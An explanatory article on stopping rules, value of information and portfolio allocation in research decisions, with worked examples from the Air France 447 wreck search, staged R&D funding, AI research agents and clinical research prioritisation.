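# Stopping rules, value of information and portfolio allocation in research decisions

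## The decision to continue, switch or stop a line of research

Stopping rules, value of information and portfolio allocation are tools from statistics, economics and operations research for allocating limited resources to work with uncertain outcomes. They apply both to a laboratory head deciding whether to drop an experiment and to a ministry dividing a science budget. The unit of decision is the line of research, which is a course of work toward one result. Its backers can continue, pause or abandon it.

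Anyone who funds research faces three decisions that people often confuse. Deciding whether to continue a line means comparing going on with it to giving it up. Deciding which line to take up next means comparing candidates, most of them untried, and a candidate may be attractive mainly because one inexpensive test would reveal a lot about it. Dividing a budget among several lines is further complicated by how the lines affect one another, since they may all fail together because they rest on the same assumption, or one success may make the rest unnecessary. A laboratory can handle one of these decisions well and another badly, for example by promptly dropping a line that has failed and then moving its staff to something worse.

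### Sunk cost and opportunity cost

Economists leave sunk costs, meaning spending that nobody can recover, out of a decision because they are the same whichever option is chosen. William Stanley Jevons stated the principle in *The Theory of Political Economy*, first published in 1871, writing that in commerce "bygones are for ever bygones" and that the labour spent on a thing has no influence on its future value. One of his examples was the *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship that would be worth only its materials if nobody could find a use for it.

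Suppose a laboratory has spent £5 million on a line of research, needs another £1 million to finish it, and expects the result to be worth £1.5 million. The project as a whole is expected to lose £4.5 million, but the laboratory should still finish it, because the remaining £1 million is expected to bring in £1.5 million. If the expected value of the result drops to £0.8 million, the laboratory should stop, whether it has spent £5 million or £50,000. Past spending matters here only to the extent that it has reduced the work left to do.

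The comparison so far assumes that the £1 million has no better use. Its opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative the laboratory gives up by spending it on the old line. If the same money and staff could produce a result worth £2.2 million on another line, the net gain would be £1.2 million, against £0.5 million on the old line. The laboratory should then switch, even though the old line would pay for itself. The decisions to continue, switch or stop therefore all depend on opportunity cost, because a laboratory cannot decide whether to continue one line without some idea of what the next one is worth.

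Things already paid for have opportunity costs too. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026*, the British government's guide to appraising public spending, tells officials to exclude sunk costs from an appraisal but to count the other uses of resources they already own, including selling them. Suppose the laboratory's remaining work will wear out a microscope that a neighbour would buy today for £0.6 million. The microscope's original price is sunk, but continuing the work means giving up the £0.6 million, which turns a gain of £0.5 million into a loss of £0.1 million.

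People readily accept the advice to ignore sunk costs but find it hard to follow, as experiments have shown. It is also easy to over-apply. The money spent in a failed year cannot be recovered, but the failures still bear on the decision because they are evidence about whether the line of research can work at all.

### How failure changes belief

Take a line of research that is viable with probability 0.5. If it is viable, it succeeds in any given month with probability 0.1; if it is not, it never succeeds. The 0.5 is the prior, the probability held before the evidence comes in. A month passes without success. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability held afterwards, as the share of all the ways of failing that involve a viable line:

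$$P(\text{viable} \mid \text{one failed month}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 1} = \frac{0.45}{0.95} \approx 0.474$$

Of 100 such lines, 50 are viable, and five of those succeed in the first month. That leaves 45 viable lines and 50 dead ones that cannot yet be told apart, so the probability that any one of them is viable is 45/95, or about 47%. This posterior becomes the prior for the next month. Each failed month multiplies the odds of viability (the probability that the line is viable divided by the probability that it is not) by 0.9.

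| Failed months so far | Probability that the line is viable | Chance of success in the next month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.474 | 0.047 |
| 6 | 0.347 | 0.035 |
| 12 | 0.220 | 0.022 |
| 24 | 0.074 | 0.007 |

Each failed month only slightly lowers the belief that a line is viable, because nine out of ten viable lines would also have failed that month. No number of failures can prove that the line isn't viable. When to give up also depends on the cost of a month's work and the value of success, and the next section gives that calculation.

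How far a failure should lower belief depends on how likely the test was to detect success, and practical applications tend to get this wrong. The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, is a well-documented case. After two years of failed searches, French investigators asked a team of analysts to map where the wreckage probably lay. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe the method in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*. The team started with a prior over locations within 40 nautical miles of the aircraft's last known position. For each failed search, they multiplied the probability of every location by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the probabilities to sum to one. The posterior after one search became the prior for the next. This is the same as the monthly calculation, with the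 chance of detection in place of the chance of success.

One of the failed searches had used two ships to listen for the acoustic beacons attached to the flight recorders. Stone and colleagues estimated a 0.77 chance that a ship passing close enough would have detected a beacon, after allowing for beacons destroyed in the crash, so they multiplied the probability of every place the ships had covered by 0.23. An area that held half of the total probability would fall to about 0.19 once the probabilities were rescaled to sum to 1. The analysts had doubts about the beacons and drew a second map that assumed neither had worked. On that assumption, the ships' failure to hear them was no evidence of where the wreck was. Searchers found the wreck in 2011 after a week of searching, in a high-probability area of the second map that the ships had thoroughly covered. Investigators later connected a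 recovered beacon to a fully charged battery and got no signal. A published comment on the paper, *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), points out that searchers who had treated the covered area as ruled out would not have found the aircraft.

Anyone running experiments can make the same mistake. If the monthly chance of success on a viable line is really 0.02 rather than 0.1, twelve failed months should lower the probability of viability from 0.5 to about 0.44, not to 0.22. These inputs are usually judgements. Stone and colleagues argue that they have to be, since nobody can repeat a crash a thousand times and record where the aircraft lands, and much the same holds for a research idea that only one group has tried. A team can at least work out the answer under both assumptions, as the analysts did with the beacons.

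### Reasoning backward from the last decision

Beliefs will change as work proceeds, so a decision made today should allow for the decisions that will follow it. The standard method is backward induction, which starts with the last choice. The analyst works out the best action in each situation that could arise at that point and what the situation is then worth, uses those values to make the choice before it, and so on back to today's decision. A decision tree is a drawing of the same procedure, with branches for choices and chance events. According to INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, two articles that John Magee published in 1964 introduced decision trees to business readers.

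In *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, written around 1980 during the US debate over a crash programme to make liquid fuel from coal, Weitzman, Newey and Rabin give a two-stage example that shows why the order of reasoning matters. With illustrative numbers, a pilot stage costs £10 million and a second stage costs £25 million, and the reward comes only if both are completed. The expected reward is initially £30 million, and the pilot's results are equally likely to raise it to £60 million or lower it to zero.

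The calculation works backwards from the decision made after the pilot. If the pilot brings good news, the expected reward is £60 million and the second stage costs £25 million, so continuing is worth £35 million. If it brings bad news, the expected reward is zero and continuing would lose £25 million, so the best choice is to stop, which is worth zero. (The second stage may also bring surprises, but they come too late to change any choice.) The pilot costs £10 million and gives an even chance of a position worth £35 million, so its expected value is −10 + 0.5 × 35 + 0.5 × 0 = £7.5 million, which makes it worth funding.

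A funder who had to commit once and for all would reach the opposite answer, since the two stages together cost £35 million for an expected £30 million. If $\bar{R}$ is the expected reward, $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the costs of the stages and $\sigma_1$ is the size of the swing that the pilot's news can cause, the all-or-nothing test asks whether $\bar{R} > K_1 + K_2$. When the project fails that test, the staged decision asks instead whether

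$$\bar{R} + \sigma_1 > 2K_1 + K_2.$$

Here 60 exceeds 45. The all-or-nothing test does not use $\sigma_1$, but the staged decision depends heavily on it. With a swing of £15 million the pilot only breaks even, and with less it is not worth buying. The case for a tentative start therefore applies only when the early stages are cheap and informative, not when the first stage merely gets the easy work done.

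This funder has a 50% chance of spending £10 million on the pilot and getting nothing in return. Weitzman and colleagues argue that the money would not be wasted, because the option to stop made the project worth starting. But a staged plan is better than a single commitment only if the funder will actually stop after bad news. If it continues anyway, the expected value falls from a gain of £7.5 million to a loss of £5 million, the same as in the all-or-nothing calculation.

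Real projects have more than two stages, but the same logic applies. In *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, Roberts and Weitzman (1981) define the best rule for a project under continual review recursively. At each stage, the rule is to choose whatever maximises expected benefits minus remaining costs, given the information then available and assuming that every later choice will follow the same rule. They also note that a stage can be worth paying for even if it does nothing to advance the project. For example, a seismic survey doesn't add oil to a field, but it can justify investigating one that is currently expected to lose money.

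### Stopping rules and budgets

A stopping rule is a rule, set in advance, for deciding whether to continue or stop based on what has been observed so far. A budget is a fixed limit on time, money, computation or attempts that applies regardless of the evidence. People confuse the two, probably because either can end the work.

In the monthly example, "stop when the probability that the line is viable falls below 0.35" is a stopping rule, and "spend at most twelve months" is a budget. If every month fails and no other evidence arrives, the stopping rule works like a deadline and ends the work after the sixth month. But suppose that at the end of the third failed month the team obtains an intermediate result that is four times as likely on a viable line as on a dead one. The odds of viability quadruple, and the probability rises from 0.42 to about 0.74. The stopping rule would now let the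 team continue until the twentieth failed month, while the budget would still end the work after twelve months.

A fixed budget and a stopping rule each have advantages, and a line of research can use both. The Air France analysts describe the basic search problem as finding the allocation of effort most likely to detect the target within a given number of hours. Those hours are a fixed budget, and evidence changes how the searchers use them but not how many they have. A fixed budget also limits the damage when the probabilities are wrong, as they will be if the people who estimate them are fond of the project. *The Green Book 2026* recommends a similar limit when local authorities compete for central funds. The parties should agree at the outset on a margin of error for costs, beyond which further funding is not supported. But a budget takes no account of whether a line is still promising.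 Without a stopping rule inside it, it will let a dead line use all the money and will cut off a promising one when the money runs out.

### AI research agents

An AI research agent is an AI system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and chooses the next one with little human input. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) present one such agent, The AI Scientist, in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. It generates research directions within a field its user specifies, discards those too close to published work, writes and runs the code, takes notes after each experiment and drafts a paper, which an automated reviewer scores. People selected the most promising outputs along the way for the papers the team submitted to a workshop. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports five consecutive runs in which an agent, computing on a laptop and with no research input from humans,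 also chose the question and produced a revised paper. Such agents have to decide whether to continue, switch or stop a line of research. *AIM* (2026), for instance, describes an agent that keeps a pool of ideas and selects among them under a limited experimental budget.

It is easier to start a research agent than to specify when it should stop. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) says that current systems execute research well, but that deciding what to run next and which directions to abandon is harder. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists seven capabilities that a research agent needs. One is detecting a failed experiment and retrying it with different parameters, but the list does not include giving up on the question. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide to agents that do not wait for a person between experiments, warns that an agent may pursue an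 unproductive direction for too long, especially when the research plan lacks detail. The work also has no obvious end. Lu and colleagues found a strong correlation between the computation used for a paper and the score their automated reviewer gave it, so another hour usually seems likely to help. The harness, the ordinary software around the model that runs its actions, can enforce a budget, but a budget ends the run at a point unrelated to what the agent has found. A principled limit would end the run when the expected gain from the next experiment no longer justified the resources it would use, given what else the same computation could do.

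## When to stop a single project

The monthly example of a line that may not be viable becomes a decision once the work has a cost and success has a value. Suppose a project, the usual word in this literature for a single line of research, ends at its first success and then pays a prize $V$. Each month of work costs $c$, and the team can quit at any time with nothing. Let $h_n$ be the probability of success next month after $n$ failed months. The team should continue while

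$$h_n V > c.$$

If the project is viable with probability $p_n$, and a viable project succeeds in any month with probability $q$, then $h_n = q\,p_n$.

Take the earlier figures, a prior of 0.5 and $q = 0.1$, and measure money in months of work, so that $c = 1$. With a prize of 40, the team continues as long as the probability of viability is above $1/(0.1 \times 40) = 0.25$. After ten failures that probability is 0.259 and another month is worth 1.03, slightly more than it costs. After eleven failures the probability is 0.239 and the month is worth 0.96, so the team stops. In general, with prior $p_0$, it stops after the first whole number of failures that is at least

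$$\frac{\ln\left[\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\left(\frac{qV}{c}-1\right)\right]}{-\ln(1-q)}.$$

A team that plans to quit after eleven failures has a 34% chance of success and works 8.9 months on average, for an expected gain of 4.8. With a limit of 24 months, its chance of success would rise to 46%, but the expected gain would fall to 1.8. With a limit of 36 months, it would expect to lose 3.3. The cost $c$ should include the opportunity cost. If a month costs 1.5 instead of 1, the team should stop after five failures rather than eleven.

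Following this rule means abandoning some good projects. At $V = 40$, a team will drop about 31% of the viable projects it takes up, because that is how often a viable project fails eleven times in a row. Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino (2018), in *Learning When to Quit*, fitted a model of this kind to proposals submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. They estimate that 60% of the proposals were publishable but only a third of those survived review. A loss that large may be a sign of impatience, but it isn't proof, because teams that quit at the right time also lose good ideas.

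The simple rule depends only on the ratio $V/c$, so halving the cost of work prolongs a project exactly as much as doubling the prize. Ganglmair and colleagues simulated research subsidies and publication prizes in their richer model. Subsidies increased output more, but prizes did better once the researchers' opportunity costs were counted.

### Why one month ahead is far enough

The team needs to consider only the coming month, because a month that loses money cannot lead to better ones here. Each failure lowers the chance of success, so once a month is not worth its cost, every later month will be worth even less, and carrying on would only add losses. If the next month is worth its cost, working that month and then quitting is better than quitting now.

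Chow and Robbins gave the general condition in 1961. A stopping problem is monotone if, once looking one step ahead favours stopping, it will favour stopping at every later step, whatever happens in between. The textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* proves that one-step look-ahead is optimal in any monotone problem with a last possible step. Problems without a last step need a further condition. In one of the chapter's examples, stopping pays 1 at once, 1/2 a step later, 1/3 after that and so on, while never stopping pays 2. Looking one step ahead always favours stopping, even though never stopping pays more. A research project with a finite prize and costs that keep adding up does not have this problem.

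But many real projects are not monotone. Suppose the team must first spend two months building apparatus, with no chance of success in either month. If it looked only one month ahead, it would never begin. The two months cost 2 and lead to a position worth 4.8, so the project is worth 2.8. An encouraging intermediate result also breaks monotonicity, because it raises the chance of success after that chance had been falling.

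When a project has a choice of approaches, a failure can make the next attempt more promising. Ross (1968), in *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, considers an object hidden in one of several boxes. In one example with two boxes, each search costs 50 and finding the object pays 100. The object is in the first box with probability 0.4, and a search there is certain to find it if so. It is in the second with probability 0.6, and a search there then finds it 65% of the time. A single search loses at least 10 on average, and the best plan with two searches still loses 1. But searching the first box once and then the second up to twice gains about 2, because if the first box is empty, the object must be in the second. The same would apply to two rival methods for reaching one result if exactly one of them were certain to work.

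Ross also proved that it is never right to stop while some single search is worth its cost. Looking only one step ahead can therefore make a searcher stop too soon, but never too late. *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* (1973) adds a place that nobody can search, which corresponds to the project that was never viable. The paper shows that with $m$ searchable places, and a suitable limit on the penalty for stopping without success, looking $m$ steps ahead is enough.

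### How persistence grows with the prize

Doubling the prize in the monthly example, from 40 to 80, moves the stopping point from 11 failures to 19. Multiplying it by a thousand, to 40,000, moves it only to 79. Each doubling adds about six and a half months, so effort grows with the logarithm of the prize. Effort grows this slowly because the chance of success eventually falls by nearly 10% a month, which before long offsets even a very large prize.

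All this supposes that the team knows how fast a viable project succeeds. Suppose instead that it knows only that there is some fixed monthly success rate $\theta$, and that before starting it considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. This is a uniform prior. A project with rate $\theta$ fails $n$ times in a row with probability $(1-\theta)^n$, so the chance of success next month is

$$h_n = \frac{\int_0^1 \theta(1-\theta)^n\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 (1-\theta)^n\,d\theta} = \frac{1/[(n+1)(n+2)]}{1/(n+1)} = \frac{1}{n+2}.$$

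With $c = 1$, the team now stops when $n + 2$ reaches $V$, which takes 38 failures for a prize of 40 and 39,998 for a prize of 40,000, so effort grows in proportion to the stakes. The uniform prior is very optimistic about the first month, giving it an even chance of success, but a less optimistic prior produces almost the same result. A prior weighted towards slow rates, with $h_n = 1/(n+20)$, starts at the same 0.05 as the original example and still leads to 39,980 failures at the higher prize.

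If a viable project is known to have a one-in-ten chance of succeeding each month, a long run of failures shows that the project is almost certainly not viable. If the chance is unknown, the same failures mostly suggest that it is low, and the project may still be worth pursuing if the prize is large enough.

But the uniform prior assigns zero probability to a project being impossible. It gives a run of 1,000 failures a probability of only 1 in 1,001, so a team that sees such a run should probably question the prior before continuing. If the team begins with a 50% probability that the project is impossible and spreads the other 50% evenly over the possible success rates, the same calculation gives $h_n = 1/(n+2)^2$, and effort grows with the square root of the stakes.

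| Prize, in months of cost | Rate known to be 0.1 if viable; may be dead | Rate unknown; not dead | Rate unknown; may be dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11 | 38 | 5 |
| 80 | 19 | 78 | 7 |
| 40,000 | 79 | 39,998 | 198 |

Each entry is the number of failed months before stopping. The three assumptions give numbers that differ by a factor of less than eight for a modest prize and about 500 for the largest. The ratio can be that high because the prize is enormous or because each attempt uses few resources, as is often true for an AI research agent. When the ratio is high, how long to persist depends mostly on how much probability the team initially gave to very low success rates, and the team will rarely have evidence about those. This is a good reason to combine the stopping rule with a budget limit when the stakes are high.

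Both growth patterns appear in standard problems. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* describes a proofreader who catches each remaining misprint with a fixed probability on each reading. Suppose the number of misprints follows a Poisson distribution with mean 100, each reading has a 50% chance of catching each one left, and a missed misprint causes the same loss as a reading. Six readings are then optimal. If the loss from a missed misprint is a thousand times larger, the optimal number rises only to sixteen. The number of misprints already found does not affect how many the proofreader expects to remain, so the best stopping rule is to fix the number of readings in advance.

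The chapter's fishing problem can give the opposite result. An angler knows how many fish are in a lake and pays for time on the water. If the time needed to catch a fish has a Pareto distribution, which allows for very long waits, the chance of catching any particular fish in the next moment falls as $1/t$. (The chapter misprints this rate.) For a given number of fish left, the time worth spending is proportional to the value of a fish.

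### When the value of the result is what is uncertain

In the examples so far, the team knows what success would be worth but not whether it will come. Roberts and Weitzman instead study projects that backers can always finish by paying for every remaining stage in a fixed order, but without knowing in advance the value of the result. The backers pay as they go, collect the benefit only at the end and can quit at any point. They do not discount the future and are not averse to risk.

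Roberts and Weitzman make three further assumptions. First, at every stage, the backers' belief about the final benefit follows a normal distribution, whose mean $\mu$ moves up or down as results come in and whose standard deviation $\sigma$ shrinks. Second, $\sigma$ shrinks in proportion to $C$, the expected cost of completing the project, so when half the expected cost remains, half the standard deviation remains. Third, the stages are so small that the backers in effect review the project continuously.

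Under these assumptions, it is optimal to proceed if and only if

$$C \le E[\,Y \mid Y \ge \mu\,], \qquad Y \sim N(0, \sigma^2).$$

Here $Y$ is not the benefit itself. It is a normal variable with the same standard deviation as the benefit but a mean of zero, and the right-hand side is its average value when it is at least $\mu$. Writing $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ for the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal, that average is

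$$E[\,Y \mid Y \ge \mu\,] = \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(\mu/\sigma)}{1-\Phi(\mu/\sigma)}.$$

The average rises with $\mu$, so there is a cutoff mean at which the two sides are equal, and the backers stop if the project's mean is below it. For a project with 100 still to spend and $\sigma = 50$, the fraction in the formula has to equal 2, which happens when $\mu/\sigma$ is about 1.57, so the cutoff is about 79. The backers should continue with such a project if its expected benefit is 80, even though completing it would lose 20 on average.

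| Standard deviation of the benefit, with 100 left to spend | Lowest expected benefit that justifies continuing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 25 | 94 |
| 50 | 79 |
| 100 | 30 |
| 125 | about 0 |
| 200 | −104 |

With no uncertainty, the rule is to continue if the benefit exceeds the remaining cost. As uncertainty grows, the minimum expected benefit that justifies continuing falls, and it reaches zero when $\sigma/C$ is about 1.25. Beyond that point, it can be right to continue a project with a negative expected benefit. For example, a new technology that will probably turn out worse than the existing one may still be worth developing because the backers might find that it is better.

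That tolerance shrinks as the project advances. Because $\sigma$ and $C$ fall together, the cutoff stays proportional to the remaining cost. With $\sigma$ at twice $C$, an expected benefit of −50 is good enough when 100 remains to be spent. If it is still −50 when 48 remains, the backers should stop, because the cutoff is then just above −50. A project in this range therefore continues only if its expected benefit improves as the work proceeds.

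Roberts and Weitzman also give a formula for the project's value under the best stopping rule. With $\mu = C = 100$ and $\sigma = 50$, the project is worth about 7.3 with a right to quit and zero with a commitment to finish. Option pricing starts from the same idea that a right to quit adds value.

#### How far the assumptions hold

The neat formula assumes that uncertainty is proportional to remaining cost, and the case for that assumption is weak. Roberts and Weitzman call it a natural compromise between two economists, one who thought uncertainty fell faster than remaining cost and another who thought the opposite was likely in many instances. They defend it partly by arguing that little is known about how research reduces uncertainty.

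Roberts and Weitzman then relax the assumption that $\sigma$ is proportional to $C$ by letting it be proportional to $C^\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is above 1, early, inexpensive work resolves most of the uncertainty, as when engineers test small models of an aircraft in a wind tunnel. The backers should be lenient at the start of such a project and increasingly strict as it proceeds, and near the end they should require an expected benefit close to the full remaining cost. If every stage costs the same and reveals the same amount, $\gamma$ is 1/2. A project with $C = 100$ and $\sigma = 50$ then still has a standard deviation of 25 when only 25 remains to be spent, twice what the proportional assumption gives. Large projects of this kind should face a strict test at the start and an easier one, relative to the money still needed, as they near completion. Roberts and Weitzman found no explicit formula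 for the cutoff in either case and computed examples numerically.

The rule's $\sigma$ covers only the uncertainty that the work itself will resolve. If finishing the project in the table would resolve a standard deviation of 25, the cutoff is 94, regardless of how uncertain other factors are, such as the future price of oil. Uncertainty about remaining costs doesn't affect the decision if past overruns don't help predict future ones, but that condition seems doubtful for most large projects.

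The model's most serious restriction for research is that a small amount of work can change the estimate only slightly, which rules out a sudden breakthrough. Roberts and Weitzman acknowledge this, suggest the name "Eureka-SDP" for projects with breakthroughs (SDP stands for sequential development project) and leave them aside. The monthly example is such a project, with a small disappointment each month until success arrives all at once. Their model fits an engineering programme that steadily refines a prototype better than it fits the search for a proof or a drug target, which is closer to the monthly example.

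### When the alternative is another project

In the monthly example, stopping leaves the team with nothing, but most researchers who drop a project look for another. Ilia Tsetlin, Kevin McCardle and Robert Winkler analysed that choice in a 2018 paper in *Operations Research* and summarised it in *When to Abandon an Unresolved Project* for INSEAD Knowledge. Their researcher cannot reliably tell how close the current project is to completion and can drop it at any time to resume the search. They varied whether there was one reward or several, whether the researcher could return to abandoned ideas and how much risk the researcher would tolerate. In every version, the best time to quit depended mainly on how quickly new projects turn up and how quickly successful ones produce rewards. It hardly depended on a project's probability of success, as long as that probability was below about 50%.

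This looks inconsistent with the monthly example, where belief in the project decides everything. A simple version of the problem shows why it isn't. Suppose that finding a new project takes $S$ months on average, that each project is viable with probability $p$, and that a viable one succeeds at a rate of $r$ per month. The researcher wants a success as soon as possible and gives each project at most $T$ months. Minimising the expected wait gives

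$$e^{rT} - 1 - rT = \frac{rS}{1-p}.$$

The best limit depends on the probability $p$ only through $1-p$, which barely changes while $p$ is small. With $r = 0.1$ and a three-month search, the best limit is 7.0 months if 5% of projects are viable, 8.0 months if 30% are, 9.3 months if half are, and 17.5 months if 90% are. A low $p$ has little effect on the limit because it counts almost equally against the current project and any replacement.

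A researcher with many ideas should give up on a project sooner than one who has trouble finding any. If 30% of projects are viable, the limit rises from 8.0 months to 14.2 when a new project takes a year to find, and falls to 4.9 when it takes a month. The limit is also shorter when viable projects succeed faster, because a lack of success is then stronger evidence that the project isn't viable. Doubling the success rate to 0.2 cuts the limit from 8.0 months to 5.4.

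The result is useful because people can usually estimate their own pace better than the odds of a speculative idea. Although the probability of success has little effect on when to switch, it strongly affects whether the field is worth entering. In the same example, the expected wait for a success is about 62 months when 30% of projects are viable and 393 months when 5% are. The argument also applies only if the next project comes from the same pool as the current one. A researcher who knows that the current idea is unusually good, or who could move to an easier field, has to compare particular projects instead.

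### The secretary problem

The best-known stopping problem is a poor guide to research. In it, an employer interviews a known number of candidates in random order, can only rank those seen so far, and must accept or reject each one immediately. The employer succeeds only by hiring the best candidate. The $i$-th candidate is the best so far with probability $1/i$, or odds of $1/(i-1)$. The optimal rule is to accept a best-so-far candidate once the odds for all later candidates sum to no more than 1. With ten candidates, the employer should reject the first three and then accept the next one who beats everyone before, which finds the best candidate about 40% of the time. For long lists, both the share to reject at the start and the chance of success approach 37%.

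This problem is hard because the employer cannot call back a rejected candidate. If callbacks were possible and interviews were free, the employer would see all ten candidates and hire the best. Research results, by contrast, mostly stay available, so a laboratory that tries five methods can return to the second. In Weitzman's 1979 model of search, the searcher can therefore keep the best result found so far, and stops because looking further has a cost. If each trial costs 2 and yields a result worth anything from 0 to 100 with equal probability, the laboratory should continue until its best result is worth at least 80, because from there another trial is expected to add no more than 2.

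*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* shows that in a problem like this, the threshold stays the same even if old results are lost, because someone who knows the range of possible values never wants to return to a value below it. The 37% rule therefore also depends on the employer knowing only the candidates' ranks and placing no value on the second-best candidate. A laboratory may come fairly close to those conditions when recruiting a researcher in a competitive market, but not when choosing among its own experimental results.

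## What further information is worth

In the examples so far, a team learns about a line of research mainly by working on it. The team can also gather evidence separately, for instance by running a trial before adopting a treatment. The value of information is the expected gain from making a decision with a piece of evidence rather than without it, and this is the most anyone should pay for the evidence.

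Suppose a health service is deciding whether to adopt a new treatment. Adopting it is equally likely to bring a gain of 100 or a loss of 80, and not adopting it brings 0. The expected gain from adopting is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 10, so if the service has to decide now, it should adopt. If it could first learn for certain whether the treatment works, it would adopt only if it did, and its expected gain would be 0.5 × 100 = 50. The difference, 40, is the expected value of perfect information. No study can be worth more than this, so the service can turn down any trial that costs more than 40 without examining its design.

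Real trials can give the wrong answer. Suppose one is right 80% of the time, whether or not the treatment works. Half the time the result is positive, which raises the probability that the treatment works to 0.8 and makes adoption worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 80 = 64. Otherwise the result is negative, and the service does not adopt the treatment because adoption would lose 44 on average. Deciding after the trial is therefore worth 0.5 × 64 = 32, compared with 10 for deciding now. The difference, 22, is the trial's expected value of sample information, and the service should run the trial if it costs less than that.

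In general, let $U(a,\theta)$ be the payoff from action $a$ when the unknown state of the world is $\theta$, and let $x$ be the result of a study. Then

$$\text{EVPI} = E_\theta\big[\max_a U(a,\theta)\big] - \max_a E_\theta\big[U(a,\theta)\big],$$

$$\text{EVSI} = E_x\big[\max_a E_{\theta \mid x}[U(a,\theta)]\big] - \max_a E_\theta\big[U(a,\theta)\big].$$

The last term in each formula is the value of choosing now. In the first term, the maximum is inside the expectation because the decision-maker chooses after learning something.

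Measures of the value of information date from around 1960, and *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes three versions. Robert Schlaifer used the expected gain in money in 1959. Howard Raiffa and Schlaifer used the increase in expected utility in 1961, and Ronald Howard, who published "Information Value Theory" in 1966, used the highest price worth paying for the information. The three agree for anyone who cares only about average gains but can differ for someone averse to risk.

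### Results that cannot change a decision

Suppose the trial is positive and somebody proposes an identical second one. Another positive result would raise the probability that the treatment works from 0.8 to 0.94. A negative one would return it to 0.5, where adoption is still worth 10. The service would adopt either way, so the second trial is worth nothing. After a negative first trial, a second one has a 32% chance of being positive. A positive result would return the probability to 0.5, and the service would adopt for an expected gain of 10, so the second trial is worth 0.32 × 10 = 3.2.

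Information has value only if it could change a choice. A team can check this without arithmetic by writing down, before an experiment, what it would do after each possible result. If it would do the same thing every time, the experiment isn't worth running for that team. It may still be worth running for somebody else, since a replication that would not change a laboratory's plans might change a regulator's. Value-of-information calculations are least reliable for basic research, because nobody can list all the choices that a basic result may eventually affect.

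After a positive result, a second trial is worth nothing on its own, but a second and third together are worth about 7.0. There is a 16% chance that both would be negative, and the service would then avoid an expected loss of 44. If each trial costs 3, the service should run a second, and a third only if the second is negative, at an average cost of about 4.0. A service that looked only one trial ahead would stop too soon, as in Ross's problem of the object hidden in boxes.

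### Why a little information can be worthless

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that a small amount of information can be worth less than it costs even when a larger amount would be worth more than it costs. In the treatment example, the service changes its decision only if the probability that the treatment works falls below 80/180, or about 0.44. A negative result from a trial that is right 55% of the time lowers it only to 0.45. If accuracy costs 0.6 for each percentage point above 50%, the level of a coin toss, this trial costs 3 and is worth nothing to the service, because neither result would change the decision.

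| How often the trial is right | Value of the trial | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| 60% | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| 70% | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| 80% | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| 100% | 40 | 30 | 10 |

Any trial that is right less than two-thirds of the time loses money here. A funder who tried a little research and saw no benefit would be wrong to conclude that more would be wasted.

Radner and Stiglitz's theorem gives conditions under which the first small amount of information has zero marginal value. If information is useful at all, its marginal value must then rise over some range. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, set out three consequences: nobody buys small quantities of information, a small fall in its price can move a buyer from none to a lot, and people tend to specialise in producing it. This is an argument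 against spreading a research budget over many studies that are each too small to change anyone's mind.

The theorem requires the probabilities of the possible results and the best action to change smoothly as information increases from nothing. Both conditions can fail. A service that began with a probability of 0.44 would be indifferent between its options, so even a slight result would decide its choice, and the trial that is right 55% of the time would be worth 4.4 to it. The theorem can also fail when an experiment has a small chance of settling the question outright. Chade and Schlee still conclude that increasing returns are hard to rule out in general, and they give an example in which the value of information grows at an increasing rate over the whole range of sample sizes.

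Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, replies that the result depends on how one measures the quantity of information. He measures it by how far the evidence is expected to move beliefs. If the buyer can choose the most useful evidence of a given quantity, the first small amount always has positive value, and marginal returns never increase. If the buyer instead gets the least useful evidence of that quantity, the first small amount is almost always worthless.

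In the treatment example, a trial that is right 55% of the time reduces entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, by about as much on average as a 0.7% chance of learning the truth for certain. Yet the trial is worth nothing to the service, while the 0.7% chance is worth 0.29. So a researcher with a small budget should probably look for a test that might be decisive, even if it usually reveals nothing, rather than one that is sure to shift opinion slightly.

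### Ranking clinical research

Health economists have developed these calculations furthest, including Karl Claxton of the University of York, who has worked on them since the 1990s. Philips, Claxton and colleagues (2006) explain the usual method in *Priority setting for research in health care*. Analysts model the costs and health effects of each treatment and give every uncertain input a probability distribution. They convert health into money at a fixed rate per quality-adjusted life year (a year of life weighted by its quality), then run the model many times. In each run, they measure how far the treatment that is best on average falls short of the one that is best in that run. The average shortfall is the expected value of perfect information for one patient.

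One study can inform the care of every later patient, so analysts multiply the value of information per patient by the number of patients who will face the choice. Philips and colleagues applied this method to a class of drugs that stop blood platelets from clumping, given to patients with a type of acute heart disease. Perfect information was worth £43 per patient. There were 59,756 patients a year, and discounting reduced ten years of patients to the equivalent of about 7.8 years, so the total came to £20 million. Nearly all of it came from uncertainty about one input, the drugs' effect on deaths among patients who did not have an early procedure to open their arteries. Economists call the value of resolving one input the expected value of partial perfect information, and it helps them decide which study to run as well as whether to run one.

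The total also depends on which treatments the analysts compare, and leaving out a serious alternative can make further research look almost worthless. When Philips and colleagues added clopidogrel, a rival drug, the best choice stayed the same but the value of perfect information rose from £20 million to £389 million. It rose because clopidogrel had a one-in-three chance of being better value for money, which made the original choice much less certain than it had seemed.

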